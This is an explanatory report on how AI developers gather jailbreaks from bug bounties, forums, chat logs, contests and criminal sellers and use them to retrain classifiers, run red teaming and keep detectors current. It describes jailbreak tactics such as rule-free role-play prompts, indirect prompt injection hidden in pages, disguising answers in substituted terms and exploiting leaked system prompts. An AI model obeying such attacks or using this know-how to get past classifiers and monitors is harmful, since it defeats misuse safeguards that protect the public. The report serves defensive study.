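# Feeding jailbreaks observed in the wild back into red teaming and safeguards

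## How an observed jailbreak becomes a changed safeguard

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against harmful answers. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train their models to refuse requests for such help and add further checks. A jailbreaker gets the model to answer anyway by surrounding the request with other text or approaching it gradually over a conversation.

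*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few. Developers usually use "universal" slightly more loosely, for a single technique that works on most harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because a person without expertise would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress on a weapon, which is more than a jailbreak that unlocks one answer can provide.

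When Anthropic first promised to defend against persistent misuse, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Universal jailbreaks are now much harder to find for the best-defended models, but developers do not expect to eliminate them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible". Protection therefore depends a good deal on how well developers learn from the attacks they see. A developer can change its safeguards to block an observed jailbreak, and can also use the jailbreak in red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system (or paying others to) to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

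### The layers an attack must pass

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and developers use several together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after it happens.

The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. On OpenAI's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attack in twelve for the other layers to stop.

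The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller model that reads a request (an input classifier), an answer (an output classifier) or both together, and blocks what it scores as harmful. A blocked request can still get an answer. When a classifier flags a biology question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, the system passes the question to a less capable model. Classifiers run while the user waits, so the amount of compute they use matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce it. A lightweight classifier reads all the traffic and sends roughly 10% to a stronger one, and only the stronger one can block. The first classifier can therefore be set to flag traffic readily, because its false alarms only use some extra compute and users don't notice them.

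The last layer, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, works on logs and accounts. It can use heavier classifiers than the live system because nobody is waiting for a reply. It can also detect patterns across exchanges, such as an account trying forty versions of the same question. OpenAI sets a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic also manually vets some organisations and lets them use models without the live classifiers where their legitimate work requires it.

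### Where developers see new attacks

A developer's own traffic is the largest source of jailbreaks and the hardest to use. It contains every attack tried on the service, but the attacks that matter most are those the classifiers missed, and these are unlabelled. Offline monitoring exists partly to find them. Traffic also supplies test material. OpenAI builds one of its evaluation sets from production conversations that its existing models handled badly, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

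Bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reported weaknesses, bring in attacks that are already labelled as attacks. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and paid more for better and broader ones. It also planned to run its monitors over the bounty hunters' sessions, which it knows contain attacks, and count how many successful bypasses the monitors catch.

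Invited testers are a third channel. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's team of specialists, who look for vulnerabilities together with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The remaining channels are public or half-public: posts on social media, forums, and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic pays threat-intelligence firms to watch these.

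Many developers have much less than this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one unanswered report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager, emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both writers work on AI safety and are arguing for reform, so this is one side's account, but an unanswered report gives its sender no reason to expect a fix.

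### From a report to a new filter

If a report reaches the right team, the team reproduces the jailbreak, judges its severity, writes variants of it, and changes the safeguard. It then tests and redeploys the safeguard and adds the attack to the red team's list.

Reproducing a jailbreak can be difficult because AI models are non-deterministic, meaning the same input does not always give the same output (Microsoft, 2024). A prompt that worked for the reporter may fail on the first try and succeed on the sixth, so the team runs it many times and records the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. The team also has to find out which safeguard layer failed and whether the jailbreak works with other questions.

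A jailbreak can get past every filter and still yield poor answers, because disguising a request from a classifier also makes it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a standard set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without them, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker using the second would get unreliable chemistry answers. More worrying, the loss in accuracy depends on the attack, and the researchers expect that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

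A jailbreak's quality is one factor in its severity, which largely determines how fast and how drastically developers respond. Developers have begun to draft common severity scales. Anthropic names four considerations in choosing a response: whether the jailbreak is already public, how good and how universal it is, what each remedy would cost, and how each remedy would affect legitimate users. Under its plan, it can often adjust existing classifiers in one to ten days. This is a form of rapid response, the practice of changing a safeguard soon after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak. Attacks that expose a deeper flaw may require a new design, which takes weeks to months. Cunningham and colleagues describe one such flaw. Some attackers had the model answer in substituted terms, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. The remedy was a classifier that reads the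 answer together with the question.

A classifier trained on a single captured jailbreak may learn only its wording, so developers use a language model to write many variants, a step known as proliferation, and train on those. They can also adjust the classifier without retraining it. A classifier scores each text and blocks those above a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic can also rewrite the classifier's constitution, the written rules about what to block and allow, and generate new training data from it. Developers can also retrain the main model to refuse such requests.

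Testers have to check separately whether the new version still stops the old attacks, whether it stops attacks that were not in the training data, and whether it leaves harmless requests alone. For the first check, OpenAI runs regression tests, a software engineering term for repeating every earlier test after each change. For the second, it matters a great deal whether the test attacks resemble the training examples (in-distribution) or do not (out-of-distribution), since success on the first kind is weak evidence of success on the second.

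Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. It divided them by date and trained a classifier on variants of the first half, which cut the attack success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is sensible because defenders also have to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But both halves came from one exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones, and the figure should be read as a result for fairly similar attacks. OpenAI's test for Astra was somewhat harder, because half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak evaluations came from an automated attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data.

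Redeploying a classifier takes longer than training it. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could add days. A developer can use part of that time for a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything, to measure its flag rate before it affects customers. Based on these times, Anthropic expected in May 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for one day in every five to ten, or less. The report doesn't include a count of such days to support that estimate.

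Finally, the attack is added to the list that the red team and the regression tests will use against every later model. This list becomes outdated over time. OpenAI notes that its older models score low on the fixed jailbreak set because the prompts were made to defeat older models. A high score shows that known attacks are still blocked. To find new ones, OpenAI runs new rounds of automated red teaming before a release.

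### Why this differs from patching software

The terms "patch" and "bounty" come from computer security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute expect bounties for safeguard bypasses to help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. The comparison holds up well for collecting reports, but it is weaker for what happens afterwards.

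A software flaw usually sits at an identifiable place in the code, so an engineer can correct those lines and the old exploit stops working for everybody. A classifier instead learns a boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples. As CNAS explains, better data can sharpen that boundary, but no model generalises perfectly from its training data. An attacker can reword a request endlessly, and each version lands at a slightly different point relative to the boundary, so even a good repair still lets some attempts through. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained after a reported bypass of Fable 5 blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases.

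How much this matters is in dispute. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both descriptions fit some attacks, and Anthropic's two speeds of response allow for both. Google's point is an odd reason for not taking reports, though, since a defect that takes months to repair is one to hear about early. Models also have an advantage that software often lacks. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguard for all users at once, without waiting for them to install anything. (Nobody can do this for models whose weights the public has already downloaded.)

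Shifting a classifier's boundary also very often takes away something honest users wanted, which a software patch seldom does. In Anthropic's rapid-response trial, the classifier went from blocking 17.9% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions to blocking 21.5%. The company thought that more harmless biology in the training data would probably bring the rate back down. Anthropic has also used the same process to loosen a classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, a very wide safety margin (the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so as to miss fewer harmful ones). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to allow benign uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that harmful content still generally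 triggered it. In testing, biology-related transfers to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service illustrates why small error rates cause so much trouble. It receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The classifier flags 950 of the attacks. It also flags 9,999 harmless requests, which is 0.1% of the 9,999,000 total. Of the 10,949 flags, 950 (8.7%) are correct. The classifier is good by any ordinary standard, but most of its flags are wrong because there are 9,999 harmless requests for each attack. Catching a larger share of the attacks would hardly raise the percentage of correct flags, as the variations below show.

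| Attacks caught | False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 0.05% | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.01% | about 1,000 | 49% |

Real systems operate in this range. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. On the hypothetical service, the last two rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 blocked requests a day.

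The classifier's false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, here 5%, or 50 attacks a day. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's multi-turn tests account for this by giving the attacker a limited number of attempts and counting the defence as successful only if they all fail.

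Persistence also makes an attacker easier to detect, because 19 flags on one account are far stronger evidence than one flag on each of 19 accounts. But false alarms are not random. A toxicologist asks questions near the boundary all day, so her account can come to look a lot like an attacker's. If false alarms were random, an honest user who sent 20 requests would get three or more flags only about once in a million times.

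## Jailbreak communities and prompt collections as a source

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January 2023 Reddit users were sharing prompts that made it ignore its rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, in which the user asks the model to play a character with no rules. Anyone could copy these prompts, including the developers of the models they worked on. Jailbreakers have since moved on to code repositories, prize competitions and criminal forums, and researchers have found thousands more jailbreaks in logs of ordinary conversations. Some of these sources are much more useful to developers than others.

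### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tried to find out how many jailbreak prompts existed and how well they worked. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The first version of the paper, from August 2023, covered 666 jailbreaks. By December, the team had collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. They identified jailbreaks by the tags that users put on their own posts, such as "Jailbreak", and then checked the results by hand. Three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

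The team then grouped the jailbreaks into "communities" of similar texts, not people. It computed the Levenshtein distance between each pair of prompts, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. It linked the pairs that were similar enough and ran an algorithm that finds densely linked clusters, which gave 131 communities. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these spread for 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The 11 larger ones spread for 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Because the method compares spelling, it separates prompts that express the same idea in different words, so there were probably fewer than 131 distinct ideas.

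To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the team prepared 390 questions on 13 topics from OpenAI's list of forbidden uses. It put each question to six models, five times with each of 55 jailbreaks from the larger communities. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the most effective one. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, so a developer that watched these sites would have had months to respond to it. The team sent its findings to OpenAI and three other model developers, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the report when the team submitted its paper.

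When the team repeated the test on that year's March, June and November versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rates were 68.5%, 67.1% and 10.3%. The November version refused even simple arithmetic questions placed inside an old jailbreak, so the team suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text and ignored the question. Such a safeguard takes few resources, but light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Developers now use proliferation to avoid this weakness.

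Much of this is now dated. One of the three websites stopped updating in May 2023, the community closest to the original DAN stopped spreading after October 2023, and the models in the study are several generations old. But some old prompts still work. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, DAN prompts had a success rate of 31.8%, excluding one unusually easy task. Researchers who study the best-defended models now look for attacks elsewhere. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and academic papers.

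### Finding tactics in ordinary conversations

Forums show only the jailbreaks that people choose to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities, describes a way to find others in two collections of real conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Nobody had instructed the users to attack the chatbots.

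The team first selected the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. Many of these were plain harmful requests with no trick in them. To filter these out, the team sent each prompt to a model with light safety training, which refuses most plain requests, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that still got a harmful answer. The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then identified the underlying request and the tactics in every prompt, and defined any tactics that were new. It found 105,438 uses of tactics. Many were the same tactic under another name, so the team grouped them by the similarity of their definitions into 5,688 clusters, which include tricks of genre, formatting, tone and context.

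When the team applied the same method to the 666 prompts in the first version of Shen's collection, it found only 510 clusters. The researchers conclude that chat logs contain a greater variety of tactics than forum prompts do. The logs did yield more clusters in total, but the team had 25 times as many prompts from them, and the forum prompts yielded more clusters per prompt (0.77 against 0.34). Neither comparison is quite fair, because new clusters become rarer as a collection grows.

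To make new jailbreaks, the team drew a few tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a harmful request. Two filters then removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. This resembles proliferation, which generates variants of one captured jailbreak, but WildTeaming recombines tactics from thousands of users, so it can produce combinations that nobody has tried.

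The team used the method to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with model responses. About 50,000 prompts are plain harmful requests and 83,000 are jailbreaks of such requests, all paired with refusals. The other half, meant to teach the model when to answer, has about 50,000 harmless questions that look alarming, such as how to kill bacteria when preparing raw fish, and 79,000 harmless questions written in the style of a jailbreak.

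The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions without some parts of the safety data to see what each part contributed.

| Safety data in training | Success of new jailbreaks made by the same method | Success of DAN prompts | Harmless jailbreak-style questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
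| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and jailbroken | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests helped only a little against jailbreaks. Training on harmful requests alone stopped almost every jailbreak made by the same method, but the model then refused over half of the harmless questions in jailbreak style. It had apparently learned to treat the style as a sign of harm, much as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023 when it refused arithmetic. Adding the harmless examples cut these refusals to 1.6% (4 of the 250 test questions).

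The harmless examples were also associated with better protection against DAN prompts, whose success rate fell from 36.7% to 14.0%. One possible reason is that a model that can't rely on style has to focus more on what the user is asking for, which generalizes better to unfamiliar jailbreaks. The 14.0% is also a more realistic estimate of protection than the 1.7%, because the DAN prompts came from another source. But some users in the chat logs had probably pasted in DAN prompts, so the test was not entirely new to the model.

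The added training did little harm to general ability. The full version scored 1.7% lower on one instruction-following test and 7.7% higher on another than the model trained without safety data. But this was a small model, and the companies with the strongest models keep their safety training data private, so outsiders can't tell whether the same method would improve on what those companies already do.

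### Public repositories and prize competitions

The closest successor to the forum prompts of 2023 is L1B3RT4S, a collection on the code-hosting site GitHub. It was created by an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who has also claimed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S* lists 12,818 stars for the collection, which are roughly bookmarks by GitHub users. Failure First, a little-known testing project, counted 149 prompts for 40 platforms in it. Pliny's motives are partly political, and an interview summarised in Downes (2025) was about whether guardrails censor the people who use AI models.

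Some red teams use the collection directly. Promptfoo's *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs* documents a testing plugin that downloads prompts from the repository, picks some at random and checks whether a model refuses them. This takes almost no effort and keeps the test current. But a team can't easily compare this month's score with last month's, because the prompts may have changed. A good score also proves little, since any developer can read the repository and block the exact wording of its prompts.

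Competitions produce fresher attacks, and the organisers check that the attacks work. The security company Gray Swan runs an online "arena" where people attack anonymised models for prizes. Most of its large contests concern agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. Agents are exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user.

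*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the AI Security Institute. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

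Gray Swan then turned the attacks into a benchmark. It checked the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario succeeded at least once in nearly all of them on most models. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private so that criminals could not copy the attacks and developers could not tune their models to them.

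A later contest tested whether an attacker could also hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in step with attempts until the end, so the contestants had not begun to run out of weaknesses to exploit.

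The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave the British and American government institutes all the results, and gave the public 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which worked on closed models. A developer therefore receives already labelled attacks on its own product, which saves it most of the work of reproducing them.

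Dziemian and colleagues also warn that fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, and they planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection, the developer behind that report, has also joined other companies in sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use.

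Gray Swan now also publishes comparisons. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to the news site iAfrica, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Within 15 prompt injection attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In the tracker's tests, protection against chemical and biological misuse also weakened when attackers kept trying. Several of the developers Gray Swan ranks also sponsor its contests, but it says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

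Contest attacks are stronger than most real ones. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants see the conversation before the attack and told them exactly which action to trigger, and they describe their results as an upper bound. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections that people had placed on web pages. These worked in 5 of 800 trials on closed models (0.6%) and in 50 of 1,200 on small models (4.2%). Contest attacks are therefore probably better for training a defence, while injections from real pages are better evidence of what attackers currently try.

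### Sellers on criminal forums

Claims on criminal forums are harder to judge because people there have a reputation to build or a product to sell. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), by the head of threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on getting Claude Opus to write malware. It named six techniques, some of which involve lying about who is asking and why. On 21 June, Trim announced an automated scanner for weaknesses in websites and said that Claude Opus 4.8 handled the most serious findings. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help make money from the scanner.

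It is uncertain how well any of this worked. Maor relies on what Trim wrote, including a claimed 90% success rate for one technique, and on another forum user's reply confirming the methods. He reports no test of his own. Trim evidently expected refusals, since the tutorial recommended other models for cases where Claude refused. The product also includes 14 conventional scanning tools, so it could produce a convincing report even if the jailbroken model added little.

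Maor focuses mostly on Trim's claim to have adapted a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. A system prompt contains the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation, and Maor calls it the primary mechanism for telling Fable 5 what it must never do. He probably overstates the damage from the leak, since refusal training and classifiers still work when an attacker knows the system prompt.

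The tutorial would have been useful to Anthropic even if Trim exaggerated, because it appeared 100 days before the product and Anthropic expects to make many classifier adjustments within ten days. It also pointed readers to black-market access keys for Claude. Changing a classifier doesn't stop resold keys from working, but Anthropic can look for the accounts behind them.

Much of the other material on these forums is even less certain. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by ZeroFox, another threat-intelligence company, describes a forum user who claimed, a day after Fable 5's release, to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt, and who shared a file and a demonstration. A Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged" and cautions that it can't always verify its information. It had found no offers of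 Fable 5 jailbreaks on Telegram by 16 June, but the model had been out for only a week.

Some criminal tools may also be moving out of developers' reach. Older criminal chatbots such as WormGPT relied on jailbreaks of existing models, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The maker of Xanthorox, a newer chatbot, claims to run its own models on its own servers. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI see none of its traffic, and changes to their safeguards would not affect it.

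### Deciding which finds to act on

A developer that follows all these sources will find far more jailbreaks than it has time to investigate, and popularity is a poor guide to which ones matter. Shen and colleagues tested 129 rarely shared prompts from the smaller communities, and 16 of them worked on GPT-3.5 more than 95% of the time. Half of those 16 came from Discord.

Developers are also most likely to be late in finding jailbreaks that start on Discord. One community of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers think this may have been deliberate, because users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. On average, prompts reached the sharing websites 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. Public sites therefore reveal some jailbreaks early and others very late, and the late ones may include those that users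 most want to keep working.

Many jailbreaks found in these communities won't reproduce. Nearly four in five of the accounts that shared a jailbreak in Shen's study did so only once, and commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked at all. The developer has to test each jailbreak on its current models and also ask the same questions without it. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the study's questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and only 89.6% with one, so counting those answers as successful attacks would make a useless prompt look dangerous. On illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the share of questions answered from 5.3% to 51.7%. A developer could save time by testing new prompts only on questions that its model normally refuses.

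The wording of real jailbreak prompts is valuable even when the prompts are old. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that automated methods that search for an attack mathematically often produce gibberish, and it treats natural wording as a strong sign that an attack is difficult to defend against. Most of the jailbreaks in Shen's study closely resembled ordinary role-play prompts from people who wanted a game or a story. Prompt-sharing sites supply examples of both, which a classifier needs to tell them apart.

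Consent is more awkward. The ethics board at Shen's institution did not consider the study human-subjects research, because the data were public and the team had no contact with the users. The team also reported only aggregate results and did not try to identify anyone. But some of the Discord servers were invitation-only, and some users had asked people not to share their prompts further. They wanted to avoid detection, which is a weak reason for researchers to keep the prompts private.

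People whose conversations end up in chat logs have stronger grounds to object to the reuse of their messages. Someone who lets a research project record their chats has not clearly agreed to have them analyzed for attack tactics, and people tell chatbots private things. WildTeaming reduces the problem somewhat by using new training prompts that a model wrote from general tactics, rather than users' own messages. Training on attacks from arena contests raises the least concern, because contestants know from the start that others will study and reuse their attacks.

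## Ten months of user conversations: how fast detectors go out of date

A developer that trains a classifier on captured jailbreaks also needs to know how long it will stay accurate. As users' topics and attackers' methods change, live traffic gradually stops resembling the training data, a problem called distribution shift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this shift harms jailbreak detectors, using prompts dated from February to December 2023. It also tested two ways to keep up with new jailbreaks without having people label them.

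### Where the prompts came from

The dataset contains 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat, one of the chat collections used in WildTeaming. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers sent each message to Mistral, a small open-weight model, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag harmful answers. They read the 1,200 messages that produced flagged answers and found 54 jailbreaks. Jailbreak attempts that failed on Mistral may still be among the harmless prompts.

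Most of the jailbreaks came from outside the logged conversations, including about 3,000 from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The team collected 188 archived copies of the site, which listed 76 usable jailbreaks. To simulate their use, it drew ten at random for each day. Half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The team then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak drawn.

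Nearly all the others came from Shen and colleagues' forum collection, which the team had to relabel. Only about a third of the 2,674 postings it checked contained a universal jailbreak. Many of the rest were role-play stories that worked only for explicit content.

The timing of the jailbreaks is fairly realistic, because real votes determined when each one rose and fell. But a few dozen jailbreaks account for three quarters of the attack prompts, each appearing about 40 times on average, so a detector that learns one can recognise its repeats. The detector may also have learned differences in style between the two sources. The simulated attackers never reword a prompt after the detector blocks it. Error rates on live traffic would probably be higher for these reasons.

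### A fixed detector on later months

The team trained a detector on the first month of data, using a 3-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and tested it on the next nine months. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, averaging about 4% over the whole test.

On the hypothetical service from the first section, which receives 1,000 attacks a day, that would raise the number of missed attacks from 2 a day to 55. Even so, at a looser false positive rate of 1%, the fixed detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%. PromptGuard is a much smaller model and was not trained on this traffic.

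### Retraining each week on the detector's own labels

The usual remedy is to have people label recent prompts and then retrain, which is expensive for a service with millions of users. Piet and colleagues used self-training instead. People label only the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them. The detector classifies every prompt that arrives the following week. At the end of each week, the team adds that week's prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far to classify the next week's prompts.

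This cut the average false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%. For comparison, the team also retrained a detector each week on the correct label for every prompt. Its false negative rate was also 0.3%, so on this dataset human labels after the first month did not lower the rate further.

A detector can improve by learning from its own verdicts if jailbreaks change in small steps. For example, a jailbreak in May might be a reworked version of one from April. The April detector is a little less confident about it but still labels it an attack, and the next detector learns the new wording from that label. The April detector might have missed a June version, but the updated detector catches it because it is close enough to the May version. Consistent with this, the fixed detector's confidence fell slowly in the team's data, and the self-labels were almost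 identical to the true ones.

The same process can make errors permanent. If a jailbreak is so new that the detector labels it harmless, it enters the training set with that label, and the next detector learns to let it through. Malware researchers have encountered the same problem, which *ADAPT* (2025) calls self-poisoning. Keeping only high-confidence labels isn't enough to prevent this, because even highly confident predictions can be wrong, as *MORPH* (2024) points out.

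To find out when self-training breaks down, Piet and colleagues started with less labelled data, retrained less often and used cheaper models. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and schedule | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
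| One week of human labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of human labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Smaller model, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Only the last layer trained, one month of human labels, weekly retraining | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

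In four of the six rows, self-training did worse than leaving the detector alone. The team ran most of these variations only once, and the fixed detector's results varied by about two percentage points between runs, so some of the small differences may be noise. For example, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7% for the detector that started from one week of labels, a difference small enough to be noise. The last column gives stronger evidence that wrong labels explain most of the failures, because every version did well with true labels.

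The team also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about. Misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than with no retraining. Uncertain prompts can be the most useful for training, but the detector is also most likely to mislabel them. *MORPH* describes a sensible compromise for malware, in which experts label a few selected samples and the model labels the rest.

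### Finding jailbreaks by what they do

Self-training can only help a detector keep up with jailbreaks it already partly detects. Active monitoring, the team's other method, tests whether a prompt behaves like a universal jailbreak, regardless of its wording.

The monitor starts with prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. GPT-4o mini separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, which it did correctly 95% of the time in a test. The monitor then replaces the request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the ten new prompts to Mistral. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

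Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers prevents a common mistake. A long story written to produce one violent scene may produce that scene whichever request the monitor inserts, so all ten answers would contain the same kind of harm.

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. The monitor missed 18.5% of all attempts because it skips those that fail. Missing failed attempts matters less, although some may have failed only because the request attached to them was mild.

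The monitor did much better than the self-trained detector on attacks unlike any in the dataset. Two automated attack methods generated the test prompts. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% from one method and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor's accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months, because it has no training data to go out of date.

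The monitor needs no human labels, but its false positive rate is too high for it to retrain a detector unsupervised. When the team let it relabel everything that the self-trained detector had passed, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. On the hypothetical service, that means one more attack caught each day and 10,000 more harmless requests blocked. Piet and colleagues instead suggest using the monitor to bring possible new jailbreaks to human analysts. But with a 1% false positive rate on the same service, the analysts would get about 100,000 harmless prompts a day, or over 1,600 hours of reading at a minute each, so they would have to read a sample or group similar prompts together.

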